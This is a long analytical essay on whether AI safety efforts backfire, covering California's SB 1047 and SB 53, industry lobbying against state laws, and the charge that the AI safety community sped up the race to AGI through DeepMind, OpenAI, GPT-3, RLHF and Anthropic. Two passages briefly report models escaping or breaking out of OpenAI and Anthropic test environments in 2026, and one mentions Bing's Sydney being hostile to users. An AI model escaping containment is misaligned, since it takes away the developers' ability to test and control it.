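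The opposition extended beyond people with money in AI. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. House Science Committee Democrats also argued in a letter that the bill couldn't keep modified open models out of California, because Californians could download models published in other states. This is what Hirschman called a futility argument, and it is hard to reconcile with Midha's forecast, because if developers in other states could keep publishing open models, the bill wouldn't have crushed open-source research across the country.

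Moving out of California would have helped a company only if the bill didn't apply to developers based elsewhere, which courts never had to decide. Engadget reported, as Wiener had said earlier, that the bill covered any company doing business in California. If so, a developer could have avoided it only by giving up customers in the world's fourth-largest economy. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill's text required no connection to California and that state laws normally don't apply outside the state, so developers could avoid it by leaving.

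Midha also described a harsher bill than the one legislators were considering. He said developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for certain dangerous purposes. As Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception*, the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. Andreessen Horowitz itself quoted that definition in August, when it complained that the wording was vague. Vague wording can also drive companies away, but founders might well tolerate it even if they would leave over an impossible standard.

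The firm supported its prediction with examples of companies that had already left or expanded elsewhere, such as Tesla's move to Texas and Apple's new campus in North Carolina. These moves show that California can lose technology companies, but the state had no AI safety law when the companies made their decisions. The firm's better example was Europe, where Apple and Meta had said they would hold back some AI products because of regulation. However, Apple was objecting to a competition law for large platforms, and it brought its main AI features to European iPhones the following spring.

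### Which predictions can be checked

Nobody can test the predictions about SB 1047 because Newsom vetoed it. Start-ups stayed in California after the veto, but they might have stayed or left if he had signed the bill. Their staying therefore doesn't prove that opponents' warnings were false or that the veto prevented an exodus.

SB 53 doesn't settle the matter either, because it left out most of what had alarmed opponents of SB 1047, including the new liability and the required shutdown switch. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for this narrowness. Someone could consistently have expected SB 1047 to drive companies away without expecting the same of SB 53.

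Some opponents did make predictions about SB 53, though. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) warned that SB 53 and four other bills would put American leadership in AI "in jeopardy". SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all based in California, and the best Chinese open models are some months behind. So the United States has kept its lead in the law's first year. This is only modest evidence against the warning, because the association was objecting to five bills together and the American lead might have been larger without SB 53.

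California's share of AI jobs and investment would be a better test of whether developers are leaving. In 2024 the state had 15.7 percent of American AI job postings, against 8.8 percent in Texas, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). More than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups went to the Bay Area. NVCA counted $31 billion raised by more than 850 Californian AI start-ups in the first seven months or so of that year. The AI boom has probably raised these totals since then, so a fall in California's share would be more informative than a change in the totals, especially if it came soon after a law took effect. The figure that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies is less useful, because Newsom cited it in his 2024 veto and his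 office repeated it a year later, probably without a new count.

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, told Government Technology that SB 53's "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for states to govern the national market, which could leave start-ups facing 50 sets of rules. This prediction has partly come true, as New York followed with its own law within three months. But Hochul's changes moved that law towards California's, so a company that has prepared for one has already done much of the work for the other, and the burden is much smaller than if the two laws conflicted.

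McCune also said that SB 53 risked squeezing out start-ups and slowing innovation. The revenue threshold makes it unlikely for now that the law will squeeze out start-ups. Testing whether it slows innovation would take data on how long the required reports delay a release, and only developers have that data.

Companies' actions also help show which rules they will accept. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork drawn from about 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without making anyone safer. But it also told him that it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, whose requirements it described as similar to many that California was considering. The company evidently didn't think such requirements were a reason to leave a market, though its complaint about the patchwork could still be right.

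### The campaign to block state laws

Opponents also made the argument in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading supporter, said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium.

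That December, President Trump turned to an executive order, which The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* describes as an attempt to override state AI rules in the name of national competitiveness. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Meanwhile, the industry was raising money for elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025, announced more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The fund's first public target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its leaders said laws like his would slow American progress and help China win.

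The donors would profit from lighter regulation, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Supporters of regulation have funding too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The AI Now Institute finds better evidence of strategic use in OpenAI's record. Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and fifteen months later his company was lobbying against SB 1047. OpenAI said it opposed the bill because rules on weapons and national security belong to the federal government, which is a consistent and reasonable position. But it reportedly resisted mandatory federal evaluation in May 2026, shortly before publishing its own plan for federal rules. Its response to actual federal bills will therefore be better evidence of whether its argument is sincere than its letters about state bills.

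### The best case for the argument

The claim that safety laws slow developers down is more convincing than the claim that they drive developers away, and both are more convincing about many laws than about one. A single disclosure law is probably a small burden for a large developer. Dozens of laws with different definitions, deadlines and reports could take a lot of time from the people who test models for danger, which would be bad for safety as well as for business.

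A lead can also be useful for safety. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months making a model safer and still be first, but that delay would be harder to justify with a lead of only two months. Anyone who wants the most careful developers to have that time has reason to object to rules that use it up without reducing risk.

This is a good reason for Congress to pass one national law, but a weaker one for the 2025 moratorium, which would have stopped states from regulating and added no federal safety rules. In The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that waiting is itself a decision and that regulators should expect to revise their rules as they learn. A ten-year ban would have given regulators much less to learn from.

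The argument also assumes that the developers who gain the lead will be less careful. Abiri points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and that Baidu held back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. So China isn't the lawless competitor that some American speeches describe. But many of the Chinese rules concern political content, and a chatbot that avoids forbidden topics could still help someone build a weapon. American developers aren't reliably careful either, as the escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments in 2026 showed. Whether the assumption holds depends on whether developers in each country test for the same dangers and delay a release when the results are bad.

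### Deregulation as the thing that backfires

Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, makes the opposite argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which describes a "Regulation Sacrifice" in which governments give up safeguards to gain speed and end up less secure. This is also a backfire claim, but against deregulation, and it needs the same kind of evidence.

Abiri first disputes the idea that a lead in AI lasts. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains only a brief advantage by dropping its safeguards.

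That is a fair point, but it also complicates the case for regulation. When the gap is small, even a short delay can change who is ahead. Fast imitation also limits what one country's safeguards can achieve, because a dangerous capability that American developers withhold may soon appear elsewhere.

Abiri next argues that well-designed rules don't slow innovation much and may speed it up. Most of the evidence comes from other industries. The typical review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But this compares a slow regulator with a faster one, and the question in AI is often whether to have a regulator at all. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15 percent more money, but firms that apply and are accepted may be more promising to begin with. As early evidence about AI, Abiri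 cites a survey in which investors wanted clearer rules, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

Abiri is more persuasive about Europe. Opponents of SB 1047 had cited Europe's technology sector as a warning, for instance in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. Abiri draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Anyone who blames the lag on technology regulation has to separate the effect of regulation from the effects of these other factors.

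Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks the most. The concession makes the claim about well-designed rules hard to test, because a defender can always say afterwards that a harmful law was badly designed. It would be more useful to specify beforehand which features make a law well designed.

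The last step in the argument is that racing without safeguards makes countries less secure. Abiri expects more disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody controls. These mechanisms are plausible. For instance, if laboratories stop screening orders for synthetic DNA, more people can obtain dangerous sequences. But Abiri doesn't estimate how much any particular safeguard reduces risk, or compare that reduction with the risk of falling behind.

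Abiri also gets one example wrong, writing that the weights of Meta's Llama 3, the numbers that make the model work, leaked within days. The source is a March 2023 report about the first Llama model, and Meta deliberately published Llama 3 the following year. The difference matters for policy because better security might prevent a leak but would not stop a company from publishing its own model.

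Abiri makes a good case against scrapping safeguards wholesale, but not for every safety law. A law like SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish what they do about risk, should be worth having unless a less careful rival is only days behind. A law that delayed every new model by six months would have to prevent a lot of harm to justify the risk of losing the lead. Developers covered by SB 53 could narrow the disagreement now by publishing how many days its requirements added to each release and whether complying led them to fix anything dangerous.

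## The charge that the AI safety community accelerated the race to AGI, and the answers to it

Some critics, including members of the AI safety community, accuse the community of speeding up AI development by helping to inspire, fund and staff the companies now racing to build AGI. The community's work backfired only if it left the world in more danger from AI than it would otherwise be in. A faster race counts towards that, but the community also built up research on making AI safe, which counts against it.

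The AI safety community consists mostly of two overlapping movements. Rationalists, who try to improve their own reasoning, gathered on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky created around 2009. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Neither movement has a membership list, so people who argue about the community's influence often disagree about whom to count.

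### Who makes the charge

Sam Altman made the charge as a taunt on Twitter on 3 February 2023, writing that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He added that Eliezer Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had more or less accused people like Altman of bringing about the end of humanity, so Altman had a motive to accuse him in return. Still, as a co-founder of OpenAI, Altman is well placed to know about its history, though less so about DeepMind's.

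The philosopher Émile Torres made the fullest case for this charge from outside the community in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). Torres argues that the people who warn most loudly about AGI have done more to speed up its development than its open enthusiasts have, by organising conferences, providing funding and working for AI companies. Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to them. That doesn't follow, because people who helped create a danger can still describe it accurately.

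Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace made a similar charge from inside the community. They help run Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. In 2021 Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. In January 2023 Habryka and Pace told its users that they were closing it, and they later explained why in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka thought the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably brought AGI a good deal closer, though he felt "quite uncertain" about it. He also echoed the acceleration claim about publicity, suspecting that talk of AGI's dangers had made people keener to build it.

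People who give up their own project on these grounds are more believable than a chief executive teasing a critic. But Habryka and Pace also had other reasons for closing the office, including the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had funded much of the community, and a dislike of newcomers who seemed to care more about their careers than about the cause. Habryka wondered whether some of his gloom came from feeling out of place as the community grew more professional.

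In the Marginal Revolution post *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka's passage and agreed that the "Doomsters" were the greatest accelerationists. But he said he would give Habryka's comments "a different valence", and congratulated the movements on their influence. People who agree about what the community caused may therefore still disagree about whether to regret it.

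A 2025 post on a forum for effective altruists calls the researchers who founded Anthropic "moderate accelerationists". It describes itself as a case for the prosecution rather than a balanced analysis, but it covers the history of GPT-3 in more detail than the other critics' accounts.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind is the earliest case cited. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and danger of AGI, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. According to Torres, Hassabis followed Thiel home after the conference and asked for money, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Tallinn invested the next year. Yudkowsky's writing had convinced him that AGI was dangerous.

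These contacts matter only if DeepMind would otherwise have started later, or not at all. Hassabis and Legg were already giving talks related to AGI, so nobody needed to talk them into the subject in 2010. But few investors would have listened to them at the time. One commenter on the Lightcone post complained that people often go from "key players talked at our events" to the much bigger claim that "the company would not exist without us". Torres is more careful, and says that DeepMind might not have got off the ground without the conference, "or at least not when it did".

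Several people can each be necessary for the same event. If Hassabis needed Thiel's money and could have reached Thiel only through Yudkowsky's conference, then DeepMind wouldn't have existed without any one of the three. If each gets full credit or blame for being necessary, the shares add up to 300 percent. Showing that Yudkowsky was necessary therefore wouldn't show that he mattered more than the others.

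The evidence about OpenAI is better because its founders' emails came out in court. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records that on 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost definitely not, so he would rather someone other than Google did it first. A reader's comment on the archive adds that both men had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and met Bostrom in 2015. In an email from that November, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

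Fear of AI was plainly one of the OpenAI founders' motives, and so was fear of Google. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and reports Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Musk could have feared a rival's monopoly without reading any philosophy about AI, and the emails don't show whether he would have funded OpenAI for that reason alone.

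Musk has since accepted part of the charge. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) describes an interview with The Economist in which he said that founding OpenAI had unintentionally accelerated the race he hoped to slow down, and that Anthropic's later split from it had done so too. Musk founded a competing company, xAI, and took OpenAI to court, so he had reasons to disparage both firms, but the admission also reflects badly on him.

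### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it a role in OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the money (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It also expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk if transformative AI arrived within 20 years.

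Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She is now Anthropic's president.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, most obviously safety advocates' endorsement. A reply in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* denies that the grant helped create OpenAI. According to the reply, Altman told the foundation that it was welcome to join in and that he wouldn't mind if it declined.

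The reply is probably right about the money, since $10 million a year is 1 percent of the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019. An endorsement could have mattered more if it persuaded worried researchers that OpenAI was a responsible place to work. Interviews with people who joined in those years could show whether it did. But even according to the reply, it is hard to establish what difference a board member makes, and the only influence it describes is that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety. If that was his only influence, the grant may have done little good as well as little harm.

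### GPT-3 and Anthropic

The charge is strongest for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in June 2020. The 2025 post draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Amodei's interest in language models grew out of safety work. He wanted a model good enough to hold a real conversation about human values. After GPT-2, he argued that OpenAI should build a much bigger model as fast as possible but delay its release, and use its lead to make the model safe.

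Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000 of the best chips then available, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. Until then, researchers had considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many colleagues doubted this would work, and some wanted to go more gradually. In 2020 Amodei and others also published their "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves with more data, computing power and size, and competitors could read them.

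According to Hao, GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models. But Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and Meta's leaders weren't interested either. Both companies changed course only after ChatGPT. This is good evidence against the idea that somebody else was about to do what OpenAI did, because rich rivals saw the opportunity and passed it up for more than two years.

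GPT-3 is weaker evidence about the safety community, because Amodei was not the only person behind it. Ilya Sutskever, who directed the scaling work, wanted to test his own theory of scaling, Altman wanted to make the biggest bet possible, and Alec Radford had built the first GPT. The 2025 post acknowledges most of this. Without Amodei, OpenAI might still have built something like GPT-3, perhaps a year or two later and with fewer chips.

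In 2021 Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Tallinn led its $124 million first funding round and, by Torres's account, put in $25 million. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. Habryka had worried about this three years earlier. He thought Anthropic planned to do a lot of research on more powerful AI so that it would have a say later, and that anyone who didn't trust its leaders should see it as just another competitor in an arms race.

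### Training from human feedback

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two examples of an AI system's behaviour. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and the first system then learns to behave in ways that the second model scores highly. The researchers began with simulated robots, one of which learned to do backflips. Applied to language models, the method makes them more helpful, less likely to say something offensive, and easier to sell.

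Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had wanted to study more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems help people judge answers they couldn't check alone. Those methods also rely on learning from expensive human judgments, so he thought someone had to get the simple version working first. He denied that RLHF mattered much to companies' profits at the time, since training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and he expected companies to develop it themselves once it did matter.

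Christiano also doubted that holding the method back would have made anyone safer. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer, and that progress would then have jumped when they noticed their mistake. He expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had nearly dangerous systems. He preferred that training the first transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because companies can't raise their spending as suddenly from the higher level.

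Habryka found this baffling only two months after ChatGPT's release. He thought human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and said no other company focused on building more powerful AI had developed its own version of the method in the year and a half since GPT-3. The gap was almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to talk to, and because the public hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved since 2020.

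The evidence in dispute was a pair of models that OpenAI released in 2022, one trained to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly and the other trained with full reinforcement learning. Christiano saw only modest differences between them. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data. Some researchers also count the first technique as a kind of learning from human feedback, and if they are right, the comparison can't show what chatbots would have been like without any research on such learning.

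The second was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which was notoriously hostile to users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning, and Habryka took it as an example of the unsellable product that companies would have had without that technique. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without reinforcement learning did not. A better test would be to train the same model with and without reinforcement learning, offer both versions through the same chat window and see which one people kept using.

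Christiano did concede in the discussion that he thought the main argument for safety advocates having done harm concerned their part in training language models at all, not human feedback. That would shift the charge from his own work on human feedback towards GPT-3.

### How large was the speed-up?

Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He put his contribution at a few tenths of a percent of progress in that period, which may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is a little over three days.

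He and Habryka argued in more detail about ChatGPT. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He supposed that the total could vary by half from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to successful products. On those figures, successful products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of that.

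Christiano first objected that this left too little room for everything else that had influenced investment, from better chips to Google's decisions. He then pointed out that his objection was flawed, because when many independent causes push a total up or down, the squares of their effects add up rather than the effects themselves. A $10 billion effect was therefore not absurd, since a hundred such causes would typically move investment by only $100 billion in total (100 × 10² = 100²).

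Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AGI. Christiano thought that 2 to 5 percent more investment might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated an acceleration of 8 to 16 weeks.

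Estimates of the whole community's effect are much larger and have much less evidence behind them. In the comments on the Lightcone post, one reader had the impression that Habryka believed in a speed-up of more than a decade. Someone replied that this was "quite extreme" as an average and gave it about a 3 percent chance. Another commenter had assumed that people meant 10 to 40 years and was surprised to hear figures as low as five.

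| Whose estimate | What sped things up | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | A guess at his share of total progress |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 2–5 percent more investment |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | The same money, aimed more directly at AGI |
| A commenter on the Lightcone post | The whole community | Under 4 years | Cheaper chips would have let others catch up |
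| Another commenter there | The whole community | About 5 years | None given |
| The 2025 post | OpenAI's existence | At least a few years | Rivals' reluctance to build large models |

The fourth estimate is based on a scenario in which the community started serious work on AGI ten years early. Without the community, demand for video games would still have led chipmakers to build faster graphics processors. Eventually a large model would have become cheap enough for an enthusiast to try, and developers who started later could have covered the same ground much faster on better chips. A ten-year head start might therefore bring AGI forward by less than four years.

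The last estimate concerns when a product like ChatGPT would have arrived, not when AGI will, so both could be right. OpenAI may have brought chatbots forward by three years and AGI by six months. Nobody in these discussions tested a model of AI progress against data, so the numbers are mainly evidence of how much well-informed people disagree.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of the community often answer that someone else would have built the same things. Altman gave this as a reason to start OpenAI. Christiano points out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from ordinary Google researchers, and that Radford's first GPT was unconnected to safety work. One commenter on the Lightcone post listed people who would have worked on AI even without LessWrong, including Sutskever, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis.

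This addresses whether AGI research would have happened at all, but the charge is that the safety community made it happen sooner. A reader told Christiano that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, his work must have made no difference, good or bad. He replied that "Doing things sooner matters a lot" and that this is the main effect anything has in science. He is right, so saying that the work would have happened anyway neither excuses its harm nor cancels its benefit.

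The answer is also stronger for some links than for others. Someone would surely have thought of training chatbots on people's preferences, but it is less obvious that anyone else would have spent so much on GPT-3 in 2020, given how Google and Meta behaved. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised even $1 billion for a technology without a clear idea of what it would be good for.

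### What the speed-up may have bought

A second answer is that the speed-up was worth accepting in exchange for influence. Open Philanthropy justified its grant this way, and Amodei justified GPT-3 similarly. One commenter on the Lightcone post argued that without the community, the leading companies would have cared even less about safety. Having several leading companies that at least claim to take the danger seriously was arguably worth speeding up the race by a few years.

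To test this, we need to know what those companies did that a less worried company would not have done. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 are some evidence, since a company without worried staff would be unlikely to produce such a letter. On the other side, models broke out of test environments that summer at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the community did most to shape, and Anthropic's draft bill required less of the company than its public proposals had. If OpenAI adopted Altman's 2015 bylaw, a list of the releases its board refused to approve would be better evidence than any of this.

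Some defenders go further and say that the early start was itself good for safety. If language models had arrived ten years later, chips would have been much better, and AI might have gone from harmless to dangerous in months. Starting early gave researchers longer to study weak systems. But ChatGPT also led companies to invest heavily in chips, so the early start may have sped up hardware progress too. When a critic raised this objection, one defender agreed that the boom had brought better AI chips sooner, but still thought that an earlier start meant a more gradual change. The critic admitted to not knowing how to model it.

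### A large effect then, a small one now

Other defenders concede that the safety community helped accelerate the race but say this has little bearing on what safety advocates should do today. Suppose only 50 capable people in the world took AGI seriously in 2010. Persuading one more would have increased their number by 2 percent. If 50,000 take it seriously now, persuading one more increases their number by 0.002 percent. On this view, someone who joins a safety team in 2026 needn't worry much about speeding up AI, even if Yudkowsky should have worried about it in 2008.

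The arithmetic is sound if all recruits are alike. One critic replied that many researchers now talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, and that the few who think for themselves about what comes next are the ones who speed up progress. In this account, Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and DeepMind and caught up because its staff took ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously. If the critic is right, a few unusual recruits could still matter a good deal.

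Safety advocates may also have underestimated such effects before. Habryka recalled Christiano saying, before ChatGPT, that human feedback was unlikely to have anything like the effect it later had. Habryka said he might be misremembering, and their old LessWrong comments would show whether he was.

### Causes and blame

Another possible answer is that the companies are to blame, not the community. Altman decided to release ChatGPT, and Yudkowsky had been warning against AGI for years. In 2023 some effective altruists compared AI companies to ExxonMobil and suggested treating them as opponents. But the comparison fits Anthropic poorly, because safety advocates founded it and climate activists had no such role in ExxonMobil.

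Anthropic's leaders have played down the company's connection to effective altruism. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on an effective altruism forum, quotes Daniela Amodei telling Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and thought the term was a bit outdated. Her husband, Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders and joined Anthropic in January 2025. A company may reasonably not want a movement's label and still be connected to it.

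A backfire claim is about effects, not blame. If Yudkowsky's essays led Altman to start OpenAI, they had that effect even though Altman is responsible for OpenAI. Someone deciding whether to publish another warning or fund another cautious company should consider what other people will do with it, including things they ought not to do.

### If the charge is right

Some people accept the charge and want a different strategy. Habryka thought the community should try to delay AI even if that meant conflict with the companies. The 2025 post argues that Amodei's circle should have refused to go further once they saw the first GPT, and should have looked for allies to help them stop it. *A frontier AI company should shut down* proposes that a leading developer close and say publicly that its product is too dangerous to build. It argues that even if rivals carried on, governments could hardly ignore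 a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars.

Even if the AI safety community sped up AI in the past, that doesn't show it could slow AI down now. If Anthropic closed, its researchers might join competitors and its customers would certainly switch to them, so any benefit would depend on the political reaction. Coxon's resignation suggests that a warning gets attention when it involves a sacrifice, and a whole company closing would get more, though it's much less certain that the attention would lead to legislation.

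Lightcone's own change was modest. It closed the office but later opened Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. There it charges for most of what it provides and is more selective about whom it supports for long periods. Habryka and Pace had concluded that they were supporting the wrong things, not that all support did harm.

### One standard for credit and blame

In 2026 a former Vox journalist who now works for the foundation behind the OpenAI grant published an apology of sorts. The journalist had criticised effective altruists in 2015 for worrying about AI instead of poverty, but now wrote that they had been right about how important AI would become and deserved much more trust. The examples included Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of how AI models work internally, and Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

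One reader pointed out that predicting AI would matter does not by itself make it safer. Olah co-founded Anthropic, and Askell was an early employee, so anyone who counts their careers as a success for the community has to consider how Anthropic affected the race.

In the comments, one sceptic thought the movement had changed little, since films like *The Terminator* had already spread the idea of dangerous AI, and companies would have studied how their models work anyway because customers dislike black boxes. A defender credited effective altruists with government safety institutes, independent testing organisations and training programmes, and said that getting these earlier was a benefit even if some would have come about anyway. By the same reasoning, getting GPT-3 earlier was harmful even if it would have been built anyway. Another reader suggested that a better criticism was that early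 safety work had started the race sooner, but hadn't looked into the history.

Another commenter looked forward to donations from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which the commenter valued at about $37.8 billion. Much of the money might go to causes such as global health. The commenter thought it plausible that involvement in effective altruism led the co-founders to start the company. If the movement takes credit for the donations on that basis, it also has to accept some responsibility for whatever Anthropic has done to speed up AI.

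So safety advocates who claim to have done a lot of good through their influence can't assume that the harm it did was negligible. The table pairs some common claims with the harms that the same reasoning implies.

| Credit claimed | Cost to count as well |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's writing drew talented people into safety research | It also led some people to found AI companies |
| The 2017 grant gave safety advocates a voice at OpenAI | It gave OpenAI money and their endorsement |
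| Human feedback made research on harder methods possible | It made chatbots easier to sell |
| Anthropic shows that a leading developer can care about safety | It gives the other developers another rival to beat |

A group can be responsible for a large share of AI safety research and only a small share of AI's acceleration. Suppose 100 researchers belong to a safety field of 500 people and also contribute to general AI progress, on which 50,000 people work. They could be responsible for 20 percent of the safety research and 0.2 percent of the acceleration. But both calculations have to count the same people. If the safety community includes Amodei among the 100 when it lists its achievements, it has to include GPT-3 and Anthropic when it lists its harms, and its share of the acceleration will be far higher than 0.2 percent.

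Critics, too, should be consistent about how much influence they attribute to the AI safety movement. Torres finds it plausible that without the doomers there would be no AGI race. Anyone who thinks the doomers' essays and conferences had that much influence should accept that they also led to much of the research on AI safety. It is consistent to think the movement changed little, but that view is hard to reconcile with what Altman and Musk say about OpenAI's origins.

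This standard would be easier to apply if organisations estimated both effects before they acted. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote down the questions it would later ask about its grant to OpenAI, including whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. It didn't include an estimate of how much the grant might speed OpenAI up.

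## Reasons safety advocates may dismiss backfire criticism too easily

Open Philanthropy may have overlooked the chance that its grant would speed up OpenAI. But many safety advocates have reasons not to look for harm they may have done. Some own shares in AI companies or depend on donors who do. Others have built careers and friendships around work that critics say made things worse. They may be right to reject the criticism, but some would probably reject it even if it were true.

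### How people judge unwelcome evidence

For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The psychologists varied which research method went with which result, so neither conclusion had the better study behind it. After reading about the methods and some criticisms of them, the students rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to 8.

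Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study suggesting the death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Study suggesting it doesn't | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Both times, each group thought more highly of the study that agreed with it. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) helps explain why. It found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker. They probably think they are reading carefully when they do this.

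A second finding from 1979 has held up less well. Students on both sides said that reading the two studies had made their views more extreme, but the psychologists had only asked them how much they thought their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no repeat of the experiment that measured people's views before and after has found that the two sides moved apart. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence, so people can learn from a study even when they judge it unfairly.

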